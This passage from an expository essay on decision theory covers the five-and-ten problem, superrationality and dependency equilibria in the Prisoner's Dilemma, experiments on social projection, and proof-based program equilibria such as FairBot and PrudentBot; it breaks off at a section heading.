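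Spurious conditionals may not always have longer proofs than genuine ones. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world in which act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while act 2 pays 5. The agent performs act 1 only if PA proves that it pays 10. So if the agent performed act 1, PA would have proved that it pays 10, and by checking the agent's search PA would also prove that the agent performs it. PA would thereby prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent PA can do. This gives a short proof that act 1 would pay 0. But PA is presumably consistent, so it seems more natural to say that act 1 would have paid 10.

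*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes a repair in which the agent reasons about copies of itself, each altered to perform a given act immediately. This avoids contradiction because each copy really does perform its act. But in Newcomb's problem, altering a copy doesn't change the predictor's forecast of the original, so the agent reasons as CDT does. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* similarly objected that withholding the agent's code from its proof search restores the barrier between the decision process and the rest of the world, when the problem was to do without that barrier.

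*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences, and offers two weaker logics in which one cannot derive Löb's theorem. That removes step 5 above. The paper doesn't explain what an agent should mean by "if I took the $10" once it knows it won't.

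### Agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs faces the same difficulty. To estimate what it would get by taking $10, it might divide the probability of "I take $10 and get $10" by the probability of "I take $10". If it is certain that it will take $5, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

Adding a little uncertainty makes the answer defined but not necessarily sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do other foolish things, so going right looks bad, and the agent goes left. If the agent only ever goes left because of this reasoning, its estimate contains no information about the right-hand path itself. The agent can't correct the estimate through experience because it never takes that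 path. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* raises the same problem for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

The agent could deliberately try each act now and then, at times it cannot predict. If it could predict them, it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. But an act may have different consequences as an experiment than as a habit. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her code. An unpredictable one-off theft may do her little harm, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. If she steals habitually, the interviewer foresees it and will not hire her. She would therefore overestimate the benefit of habitual theft if she judged it by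 her experiments.

### Drescher's meta-circular decision theory

All these repairs restrict what the agent may assume about itself while it considers an act. Gary Drescher proposed letting the agent choose the restrictions. We know his meta-circular decision theory mainly through Yudkowsky's 2009 reply, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which quotes it at length. Drescher begins with an agent that knows some facts about the world and itself and performs whichever act implies the facts it likes best.

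He points out that this rule often leads to contradiction. Suppose act 7 is worth 7 and act 6 is worth 6. The agent evaluates act 7 correctly, then considers act 6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose act 6. I always maximise utility, and I know of an act worth 7, so act 6 must be worth at least 7." The agent knew that act 6 was worth 6, but its premise that whatever it chooses is rational led it to conclude otherwise.

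To compare the acts, the agent must leave out the fact that it maximises utility. In Drescher's theory, it decides which facts to leave out by asking which omissions would lead to the best outcome. It then asks the same question about that decision, and repeats this until the answer stops changing.

Yudkowsky replied that his timeless decision theory already specifies what to leave out. While evaluating an act, the agent treats the output of its decision process as if it had no causes, and recalculates only what depends on that output. Choosing act 6 would be evidence that act 6 is better, but the agent can't use that evidence when it evaluates act 6.

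Yudkowsky also objected that the agent needs some theory with which to judge the omissions, and that different starting points may lead to different stable answers. Suppose an agent that follows CDT applies Drescher's test at seven in the morning. It can see that future predictors will respond to changes it makes now, so it adopts timeless decision theory for predictions that depend on its code after seven. It can't causally affect predictors who examined its code earlier, so it keeps CDT for them. Whenever it reconsiders this odd mixture, it approves of it. Yudkowsky concluded that Drescher had a test of whether a theory endorses itself, but not yet a theory. Drescher largely agreed. He called his proposal hastily specified and too simple-minded to be correct, but still thought that some criterion was needed to say which kind of "if" an agent should use. The seven o'clock example supports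 Yudkowsky's objection because it shows that a poor theory can approve of itself, which makes self-approval weak evidence for a theory.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

Outside logic, too, a belief about oneself can help make itself true. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. People who think they are competent expect to improve, so they make an effort and become more competent. People who think they are incompetent see no point in trying and get worse.

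Suppose a student practises for an exam if and only if she thinks she has at least an even chance of passing. Her chance is 90% if she practises and 20% if she doesn't. A forecast of 90% leads her to practise and a forecast of 20% leads her not to, so either is correct if she believes it. Any other forecast would be wrong once she believed it. If she believed her chance was 60%, for example, she would practise, and her chance would be 90%.

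The student can't use accuracy to choose between the two predictions. The post suggests that an agent in this position should choose the most effective of its stable predictions, though its author isn't entirely convinced. In our example that is the 90% forecast, but only because passing is better than failing, a judgment that doesn't depend on what she will do. If she counted whatever she foresaw herself doing as rational, giving up would be as rational as practising. The five-and-ten agent is in much the same position. Its conclusion that taking the $10 yields nothing is self-confirming, but a decision to take the $10 would be too.

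The post also suggests that anyone who predicts herself well enough should never fail to do what she thinks best. A commenter replied that the part of a person that makes plans may not be the part that controls what she does. A person can accurately predict that she will stay in bed and still wish she wouldn't. Choosing a prediction helps only if believing it changes how she acts.

### Self-confident decision theories

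There is still a good argument for building facts about the agent into a decision rule, even facts the agent doesn't know. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein start from the observation that people are often unsure of their own credences (degrees of belief), their preferences and what they can do. Isaacs and Levinstein call these three things together the agent's decision situation.

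Suppose that Jane's credence in rain is one half, but she is only 50% sure that it is. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not one half and costs her $1 if it is. By her estimate the bet is worth 50 cents on average, so standard theories tell her to accept. But that advice depends on her actual credences, and given those she is certain to lose. Isaacs and Levinstein propose a principle, Anti-Futility, that forbids accepting such a bet. Under this principle, a rational agent doesn't choose A over B if A must turn out worse when the facts of her decision situation are held fixed.

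A self-confident theory satisfies the principle by computing expected utility with the agent's credences conditional on her actual decision situation. If c is her credence function, D is her decision situation, and d is what D actually is, the theory uses c( · | D = d) in place of c. Jane doesn't need to work out d, because her actual credences, utilities and options determine the answer. Both CDT and EDT have self-confident versions.

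The gain extends beyond bets about a single credence. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she considers the two equally likely. She can buy either of two bets for 25 cents each.

| Her actual credence in rain | Bet 1: $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4 | Bet 2: $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Gives it probability 0.3, buys it and loses | Gives it probability 0.2 and declines |
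| 0.4 | Gives it probability 0.2 and declines | Gives it probability 0.3, buys it and loses |

She loses 25 cents whatever the weather and whatever her credence. Under the self-confident rule, if her credence is 0.6, she declines bet 1, which she cannot win. She buys bet 2, which now has a 0.4 probability of winning, so she gains 15 cents on average. If her credence is 0.4, she declines bet 2 and buys bet 1, with the same average gain.

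A theorem of I. J. Good's supports the general claim. For any division of the possibilities into non-overlapping cells, an agent should expect, by her present credences, to do at least as well if she acts on her credences conditional on the true cell, even if she never learns which cell that is. But the theorem assumes that the agent's acts don't affect, or provide evidence about, the state of the world, an assumption that fails in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that conditional credences are more accurate and so can't be worse for making decisions. If CDT or EDT disagrees, they would reject that theory rather than their claim, but this states their preference more than it proves the claim.

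The more obvious objection is that nobody can follow such a rule. For the chance to win a nickel, a self-confident agent will bet her life that her decision situation is what it is, even if she fully expects to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories can't always guide her either, because they rely on credences she may be unable to identify. This seems right, although standard theories probably guide her more often in ordinary cases. The objection is weaker for a machine. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine programming a robot, Hal, that can't be certain of its own credences. Hal's decision function can still take those credences as inputs, and a builder who wants Hal to do well has reason to make that function self-confident.

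The self-confident rule is sometimes easier to follow. Isaacs and Levinstein consider a version of the medical Newcomb problem, in which an underlying condition causes both smoking and cancer. EDT advises against smoking because smoking is bad news, since it is evidence of the condition. On the "tickle" defence of EDT, a person who introspects and notices her desire to smoke already has the bad news, so smoking adds none. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that suitable processes of deliberation can make this defence work. Self-confident EDT needs no introspection here. It conditions on the person's actual beliefs and desires, and in Isaacs and Levinstein's version she can work out that she should smoke without knowing what they are.

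Self-confident theories hold fixed what the agent believes, what she wants and what she can do, but not what she will choose. Under these theories, performing an act doesn't make it rational. Accepting the bet that Jane is certain to lose is the wrong choice whether she accepts or refuses it. Adding the decision rule to the facts held fixed would change this. Her beliefs, desires, options and rule together normally determine her act, so every other act would have probability zero. Evaluating those acts under the evidential version would then require dividing by zero, as it did for the five-and-ten agent. The same happens if she is already certain which rule she follows.

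## Can agents cooperate because each takes the other to reason as it does?

Two players who reason alike might cooperate without an agreement or any means of enforcing one. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both argued that such players should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players are equally rational and face the same payoffs, so they will reason to the same choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, so each should cooperate.

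Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) quotes a 1983 passage in which he compares it to arithmetic. If ideal reasoners could reach different answers to the same problem, he wrote, the answer would be a matter of preference. He thought the critical step was recognising that they must reach the same answer, because a player who recognises this knows that the other will do whatever she does. This requires only that the players use the same logic and start from the same assumptions.

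Hofstadter's rule for any symmetric game is to compare only the outcomes in which both players make the same choice, and to play for the best of them. The standard is fixed, in that one can apply it without knowing what the players will do, but its result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 500 points instead of 5, two players who each tossed a coin would average about 126 points, so superrational players who could randomise would no longer cooperate every time. With the original payoffs, coin tossing averages 2.5 points and cooperating is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, the general condition is that mutual cooperation must give each player at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get.

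In some symmetric games, players do badly if they choose alike. For example, two friends would rather go to the same concert than to different ones, but each has a different favourite. If both choose their own favourite, or both choose the other's, they end up at different concerts.

| | The other insists on her favourite | The other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist on one's favourite** | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
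| **Give way** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

If the friends must choose alike, the best they can do is both insist, and they spend the evening apart. Both would prefer either outcome in which they meet. Randomising helps a little. If each insists with probability 5/8, they average about 2.56 points, but even the friend who gives way gets 3 when they meet. The Prisoner's Dilemma suits the superrational argument because the pair's best outcome there is one in which they choose alike.

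### Why matching choices may not favour cooperation

Two rational players who are sure to choose alike won't necessarily cooperate, because both will defect if defecting is the rational choice. To recommend cooperation, the argument needs two conditionals: if I cooperate, the other player will cooperate, and if I defect, the other player will defect. One of these conditionals is about an act that a rational player won't perform.

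That is awkward if shared rationality is the only reason to expect the players' choices to match. Suppose cooperating is rational, and a player asks what would happen if she defected. Defecting would be irrational, so she could no longer infer the other player's choice from their shared rationality. The five-and-ten agent had a similar problem, since it needed to know what would follow from an act it was not going to perform.

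An exact replica avoids this difficulty. If the other player's brain works just as hers does, they will make the same choice whether or not it is rational. Fourny describes a thought experiment by Rich Shiffrin in which one person makes both players' choices in turn, after taking a drug that erases her short-term memory between them. She too can expect her choices to match without assuming that she reasons well. A shared way of thinking is therefore more useful for Hofstadter's purposes than shared rationality.

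### How likely must a match be?

Most opponents are not replicas, so let p be the probability that the other player's choice matches one's own, whichever choice that is. A cooperator gets 3 points with probability p and nothing otherwise, so she expects 3p. A defector gets 2 points with probability p and 5 otherwise, so she expects 2p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 3p. EDT recommends cooperating when 3p is greater than 5 − 3p, which requires p to exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

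| Probability of a match | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5/6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9/10 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

A vague sense that people tend to think alike is therefore not enough for EDT to recommend cooperating, and neither is expecting the other player to cooperate. If he cooperates 95% of the time whatever she does, EDT recommends defecting, which earns her 4.85 points on average instead of 2.85. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if the probability that he cooperates is more than about 67 percentage points higher when she cooperates than when she defects.

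The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Busemeyer and Pothos, 2012) describes a typical laboratory Prisoner's Dilemma that pays $20 each for mutual cooperation, $10 each for mutual defection, $25 to a lone defector and $5 to a lone cooperator. The threshold for that game is 2/3. In Newcomb's problem it is just over 50%, so EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is barely better than chance.

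The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. In a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, each player's choice determines whether the other's closed box is full. With the points used here, cooperating is like taking only the closed box, which holds 3 points if the other player cooperates and is otherwise empty. Defecting is like taking that box and an open one that holds 2 points. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, have argued that the puzzles still differ significantly.

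### The case for defecting anyway

Neither player's choice affects whether the other cooperates or defects. Defecting earns a player 2 more points in either case, so each should defect. This dominance argument requires less information than Hofstadter's, because a player needs to know her own payoffs but not whether the other player is rational or what he wants.

CDT also recommends defecting when the player is unsure what the other will do. Let q be the probability that he cooperates. CDT uses the same q for both of her options because her choice doesn't cause his. The expected value of cooperating is then 3q and that of defecting is 3q + 2, so defecting is 2 points better whatever q is. According to CDT, the calculation with p is wrong because it treats the other player's choice as though it varied with hers.

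Replacing the other player with an exact replica changes none of this. A follower of CDT can agree that she and her replica are certain to choose alike, and that among players who face replicas, cooperators get 3 points and defectors get 2. She will still say that the cooperator was lucky to face another cooperator and would have got 2 more points by defecting. A defender of cooperation will reply that a defector never gets 5 points against a replica, so it's misleading to count that score as available.

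Both sides calculate correctly, but they start from different suppositions about what happens when a player considers an act. One side supposes that everything she doesn't cause stays as it is, and the other supposes that her replica's choice changes with hers. FDT also recommends cooperating with an exact replica, because it treats the two choices as the output of one procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry observes that technical work on these arguments has exposed subtle assumptions about rationality but hasn't brought the two sides to agreement.

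### Perfect prediction

Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, thinks the dispute is about counterfactuals, statements of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Standard game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only her own choice. This definition holds the other players' choices fixed, as CDT does. Fourny proposes assuming instead that if one player had chosen differently, the other would have predicted it and might have chosen differently too.

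He presents this as a third theory beside CDT and EDT. In EDT, the agent considers how likely the million is, given that she takes one box. Fourny asks whether the million would have been there if she had taken one box, and answers that it would, because the prediction would still have been correct. He stresses that this doesn't require her choice to affect the past. His example of dependence without causation is a pair of entangled particles, where if the measurement result on one side had been different, the result on the other would have been different too. This shows at most that such dependence is possible, not that it holds between two people in separate rooms.

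Fourny applies the idea to games in which the players choose simultaneously and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. He makes two assumptions:

- **Necessary rationality:** the players are rational, and would still have been rational if either had chosen differently.
- **Necessary knowledge of strategies:** the players know what the outcome will be, and would also have known it if it had been different.

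A player's guaranteed payoff is the most she can be sure of getting, whatever the other player does. Fourny removes every outcome that gives some player less than her guaranteed payoff. He then recalculates the guarantees from the remaining outcomes and repeats the process. If a single outcome remains, he calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the process takes two rounds.

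| Round | Least a cooperator can get | Least a defector can get | Guaranteed payoff | Outcomes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | One cooperates and the other defects |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Both defect |

The first round of elimination is fairly uncontroversial. If a player knew that she would cooperate and get nothing, she would be irrational, since she could defect and be sure of at least 2 points. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates.

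In the second round, suppose that both players defect and know it. Fourny asks what one of them, Row, would have got by cooperating. By assumption, she would still have been rational and known the outcome. But the first round showed that it is irrational to cooperate while knowing that the other player defects. So if Row had cooperated, the other player would have too, and she would have got 3 points. She gets only 2 by defecting, so defecting is irrational.

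Fourny adds a separate argument that cooperating is rational. When both players cooperate, Row gets 3 points. If she had defected, the other player would have known and, being rational, would have defected too, leaving her with 2. Fourny reaches Hofstadter's answer without using the symmetry of the game, so the method also works for games where the players' payoffs differ.

Someone who accepts CDT will object to the second round because, to work out what would happen if Row cooperated, Fourny assumes that cooperating would have been rational. Similar reasoning misled Drescher's agent, which knew that it always maximised utility and concluded that act 6 must be worth at least 7. Both resemble Self-PA in using the premise "whatever I choose will be rational" to work out what an option is worth. Drescher's agent contradicted something it already knew, but Row avoids this because the other player's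 choice is still open, and she can adjust her assumption about it until her own choice is rational. But if she is free to act irrationally, she could also cooperate and get nothing.

The concert game shows what happens when these adjustments conflict. In the first round, each friend can guarantee herself 2 points by insisting, which removes the outcome where both give way. In the second, giving way guarantees her 3, which removes the outcome where both insist. In the third, insisting guarantees her 4, which removes the two remaining outcomes because neither gives 4 points to both friends. No outcome therefore satisfies both assumptions. Fourny acknowledges that some games have no equilibrium of his kind, but he proves that no game has more than one and that, where one exists, no other outcome is better for both players.

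The assumptions are very strong, but players need only believe them, a point Fourny credits to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Someone who sincerely believes that others can predict her will be less likely to betray them, whether or not they can. This may describe some honest people well, but it is risky as advice, since a player who holds the belief mistakenly may cooperate with a defector and get nothing. Fourny also suggests that ordinary players could agree to act as if they held the belief and write the resulting choices into a binding contract. That would be precommitment, and his equilibrium would only help them choose the terms.

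*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) had already applied the idea to games in which players move in turn. David Hume's example of two farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry discusses, has this form. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If she helps him today, he will have nothing to gain by helping her tomorrow. She foresees this and refuses, and both lose their harvests. With perfect prediction, he reasons that if he were going to refuse her, she would have foreseen it and not helped him. He therefore helps her, and both do better.

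Fourny and colleagues prove that games of this type always have exactly one such equilibrium, provided no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The farmer is still tempted to refuse, though, because by the time he chooses, his corn is in the barn and he has seen his neighbour help. To keep his side of the exchange, he must care what she would have done if he were going to refuse.

### Dependency equilibria

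The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has proposed another kind of equilibrium, called a dependency equilibrium, that allows the players' choices to depend on each other. It is a set of probabilities for all combinations of the players' acts. For each player, the expected payoff given any act she performs with positive probability must be at least as high as the expected payoff given any other act.

Suppose each player cooperates half the time and their choices match with probability 5/6. A player then expects 2.5 points whether she cooperates or defects, so these probabilities form a dependency equilibrium.

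If both players are certain to cooperate, we can't apply the condition directly, because "given that she defects" has probability zero. The five-and-ten agent had the same problem when it divided by zero. Spohn avoids it by considering a series of cases in which every combination of choices has some probability and mutual cooperation approaches certainty. Suppose both defect with probability 1%, each one-sided outcome has probability 0.01%, and both cooperate the rest of the time. A player who cooperates expects almost exactly 3 points. A player who defects expects about 2.03, because the other has usually defected as well. As mutual defection becomes rarer and one-sided outcomes vanish even faster, these figures approach 3 and 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

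Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If the players' rare departures from the expected choice are independent, a player who departs from mutual defection by cooperating can expect almost nothing, while a defector expects about 2 points. The definition rules out outcomes in which only one player cooperates, because that player could get at least 2 points by defecting, but it allows both outcomes in which the players make the same choice. Which of the two applies depends on whether the rare departures occur together, and the payoffs don't determine that. Dependency equilibria show that mutual cooperation is consistent with evidential reasoning by both players, but they don't give a player a reason to expect a link between the choices without other evidence of one.

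Another of Spohn's models, in *Strategic Rationality*, is less permissive. It requires earlier events to be probabilistically independent of an agent's later acts, which Spohn interprets as causal independence. The first farmer's decision therefore couldn't be evidence of whether his neighbour had already helped him. Spohn also recalls criticising Richard Jeffrey's decision theory for assuming that agents assign probabilities to their own acts. A dependency equilibrium includes such probabilities for both players.

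### Do people reason this way?

People often cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because they treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's. In experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Busemeyer and Pothos summarise, 97% of players defected when told that the other player had defected and 84% when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63% defected when told nothing. Both CDT and EDT recommend defecting when the other player's choice is known, but EDT may recommend cooperating when it isn't.

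Busemeyer and Pothos argue that these figures violate classical probability, because the law of total probability requires the defection rate among players told nothing to lie between 84% and 97%. They explain the lower rate with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the payoffs push players towards defecting while another influence brings their beliefs and acts into line with each other. But the law implies these limits only if uninformed players would respond to each possible choice as informed players do. A player who treats her own choice as evidence of the other player's doesn't meet this condition, because that evidence is useless once she knows what the other player did. The results are therefore puzzling for CDT but don't by themselves refute classical probability.

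Social projection is the tendency to expect other people to be like oneself. In *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012) proposed that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others will respond to the situation as they do. They tested this in three studies with a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants advised an imaginary player who had already made a choice, and judged how rational and how moral she was. Sometimes the player could change her own choice at the last minute, and sometimes she could reverse both players' choices at once.

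Most participants expected a cooperator to defect if she could switch alone, but to keep cooperating if the other player would switch too. They expected a defector to refuse to switch to cooperation alone, but to accept a joint switch. This counts against the view that people see cooperators as acting purely on principle, because someone with a principle against defecting would not defect even when she could switch alone.

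Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone's conclusion that their data uniquely supported projection seems too strong. A player who switches alone from cooperation to defection gains 2 points whatever the other has done, so ordinary game theory also predicts this switch. With the payoffs used here, a cooperator should refuse a joint switch only if she thinks the probability that the other player has cooperated is above 5/6. The answers therefore suggest that participants expected the choices to match, but not that this expectation had led the player to cooperate. They also concern what people consider rational, which doesn't establish that it is rational.

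Projection has a statistical justification, because someone who knows nothing about how others behave can treat her own choice as a sample of one. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, accept this argument, which they credit to Robyn Dawes, for cases where no better information is available. Krueger and his co-authors say that the actual choices of two players who choose independently are uncorrelated, but that each player may still reasonably expect the other to be more likely to cooperate if she cooperates herself.

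A player's own choice may be too weak as evidence about a stranger's choice to justify cooperating. Suppose she considers every possible proportion of cooperators in the population equally probable. By Bayes's rule, she should put the probability that a stranger will cooperate at 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. The probability that they make the same choice is then 2/3, which is too low to favor cooperating, because she can expect 2 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If she has already seen five strangers cooperate and five defect, the probability of a match falls to 7/13, or about 54%.

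To reach 5/6, she would need to believe roughly that 91% of people make the same choice, while having no idea which choice it is. That is possible, but someone who has played a few such games is unlikely to believe it. An EDT agent can therefore accept projection as sound reasoning and still defect in this game.

Projection may also be a result of cooperation rather than its cause. In two experiments that Toma and Woltin describe, participants attributed more of their own characteristics to a partner when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In later studies, participants projected onto a partner when success was likely but not when it was unlikely, and in one of these studies they projected only if they would receive the credit. If expecting to cooperate makes people see others as similar, a correlation between projection and cooperation doesn't show that projection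 causes cooperation. Toma and Woltin also suspect that projection would fade in repeated encounters, as people discovered how different their partners were.

*Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* argues for the theory on the grounds that it correctly predicts how cooperation changes when the payoffs change. This is weak evidence, since a player who cared about the other's welfare would also respond to the payoffs. The effect of payoffs on cooperation is also not settled. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes knowledge of this effect as incomplete and reports three experiments with 1,993 participants to investigate it.

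Games in which players do better by choosing differently from each other are a harder test. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one person must bear a cost so that everyone benefits, and a second volunteer's effort is wasted. Ideally, a player would volunteer when she expects the other not to. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) found in a series of studies with over 1,000 participants that people instead expected others to do what they themselves did. This supports the view that people habitually project their own choices onto others, which makes coordination harder in this game.

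However, not every experiment has found projection. Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, tested co-action equilibrium, a formal version of the hypothesis for symmetric games, and found no evidence of projection in a simple game with two options. A player who relies on a stranger to reason as she does is therefore taking a risk, which the 5/6 threshold quantifies, and she would do better with some direct evidence of how the other player decides.

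## Can agents cooperate by proving things about each other?

Two computer programs can have much better evidence about each other than two strangers have, because each can read the other's source code. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program reads the other's source code, then cooperates or defects once, for the usual payoffs. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

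### Programs that cooperate with their copies

One simple program compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists four works from 1984 to 2004 that describe it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). CliqueBot can contain its own text by the same technique that lets Self-PA's axioms describe themselves. Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 2, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

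This cooperation fails if one of the texts has even an extra space. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "cooperate if the programs are equal, otherwise defect" and another who writes "defect if the programs differ, otherwise cooperate". The players had the same idea, but their programs defect against each other because the texts differ. Players who can talk beforehand can avoid this by agreeing on a text, but those who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to produce the same one.

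A looser test of the opponent's source code has other problems. A program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

A player cares about the opponent's behaviour, so her program might run the opponent's code and respond to the result. If both programs do this, each run starts another run and neither finishes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a fix in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. The other approach is to look for a proof of what the opponent will do.

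### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, both cooperate. Mutual defection also looks possible, because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first.

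The two FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev found the proof, and Barasz and colleagues give a version that doesn't require the two programs to be identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The sign ∧ means "and".

| Line | PA proves | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | If PA proves that the second cooperates, the first cooperates. | The first program's code |
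| 2 | □A → B | If PA proves that the first cooperates, the second cooperates. | The second program's code |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | If PA proves each of these things, both cooperate. | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each. | Necessitation and distribution |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | If PA proves that both cooperate, both cooperate. | Lines 3 and 4 |
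| 6 | A ∧ B | Both cooperate. | Löb's theorem, from line 5 |

Since PA proves line 6, both searches succeed and the programs do what line 6 describes. Neither program has to act before the other can find the proof, because a proof about both programs is available from the start. Someone who expects a stalemate is assuming that each program must wait for the other to act.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and search for proofs in different systems, as long as both systems contain a common part, such as PA, that is strong enough for the argument. A FairBot that uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with an ordinary one, but it can be exploited. Against a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, it uses the false axiom to prove that the program cooperates, so it cooperates while the program defects. LaVictoire, Christiano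 and Herreshoff (2014) stress that FairBots, unlike CliqueBots, don't need to coordinate on a text beforehand.

Another program in the 2022 note comes closer to Hofstadter's superrational player. It cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, the two halves of this conditional are the same statement, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. This is an ordinary logical conditional, like the one that misled the five-and-ten agent. It causes no problem here because the program cooperates when it finds the proof, which makes the "if" part true.

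### PrudentBot

CooperateBot is the program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot easily proves this and cooperates in return, for 3 points, although it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the difference. It cooperates if two conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that defects against everyone.

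CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5 points. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass both tests. The table shows the points each row's program gets against each column's program.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
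| **FairBot** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The second test needs a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. To prove that the search finds nothing, one has to prove that there is some statement PA doesn't prove, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent. PA can't do that, but it can be done in what Barasz and colleagues call PA+1, which is PA with the single added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 is weaker than Yudkowsky's system but sufficient here. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would stop cooperating with its own copies.

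PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats a third party because a proof-based program can't otherwise cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Once PA proves that a program cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, and it proves that CooperateBot cooperates too. A program that looks only at how its opponents treat it therefore can't tell the two apart.

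Barasz and colleagues use a facetious example to defend defecting against CooperateBot from the objection that it deserves better. A person with a cold is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated into a form that put her in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks she should reciprocate by infecting her friends. The example works because the virus's behaviour doesn't depend on any prediction of her behaviour. It is less persuasive if CooperateBot stands for a generous person, though the payoffs already include any concern the player has for that person.

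No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that PA proves will cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 points against it and PrudentBot gets 2. Barasz and colleagues think programs are unlikely to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they haven't found a formal definition of "best" that excludes such opponents.

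### Why FairBot doesn't have Self-PA's defect

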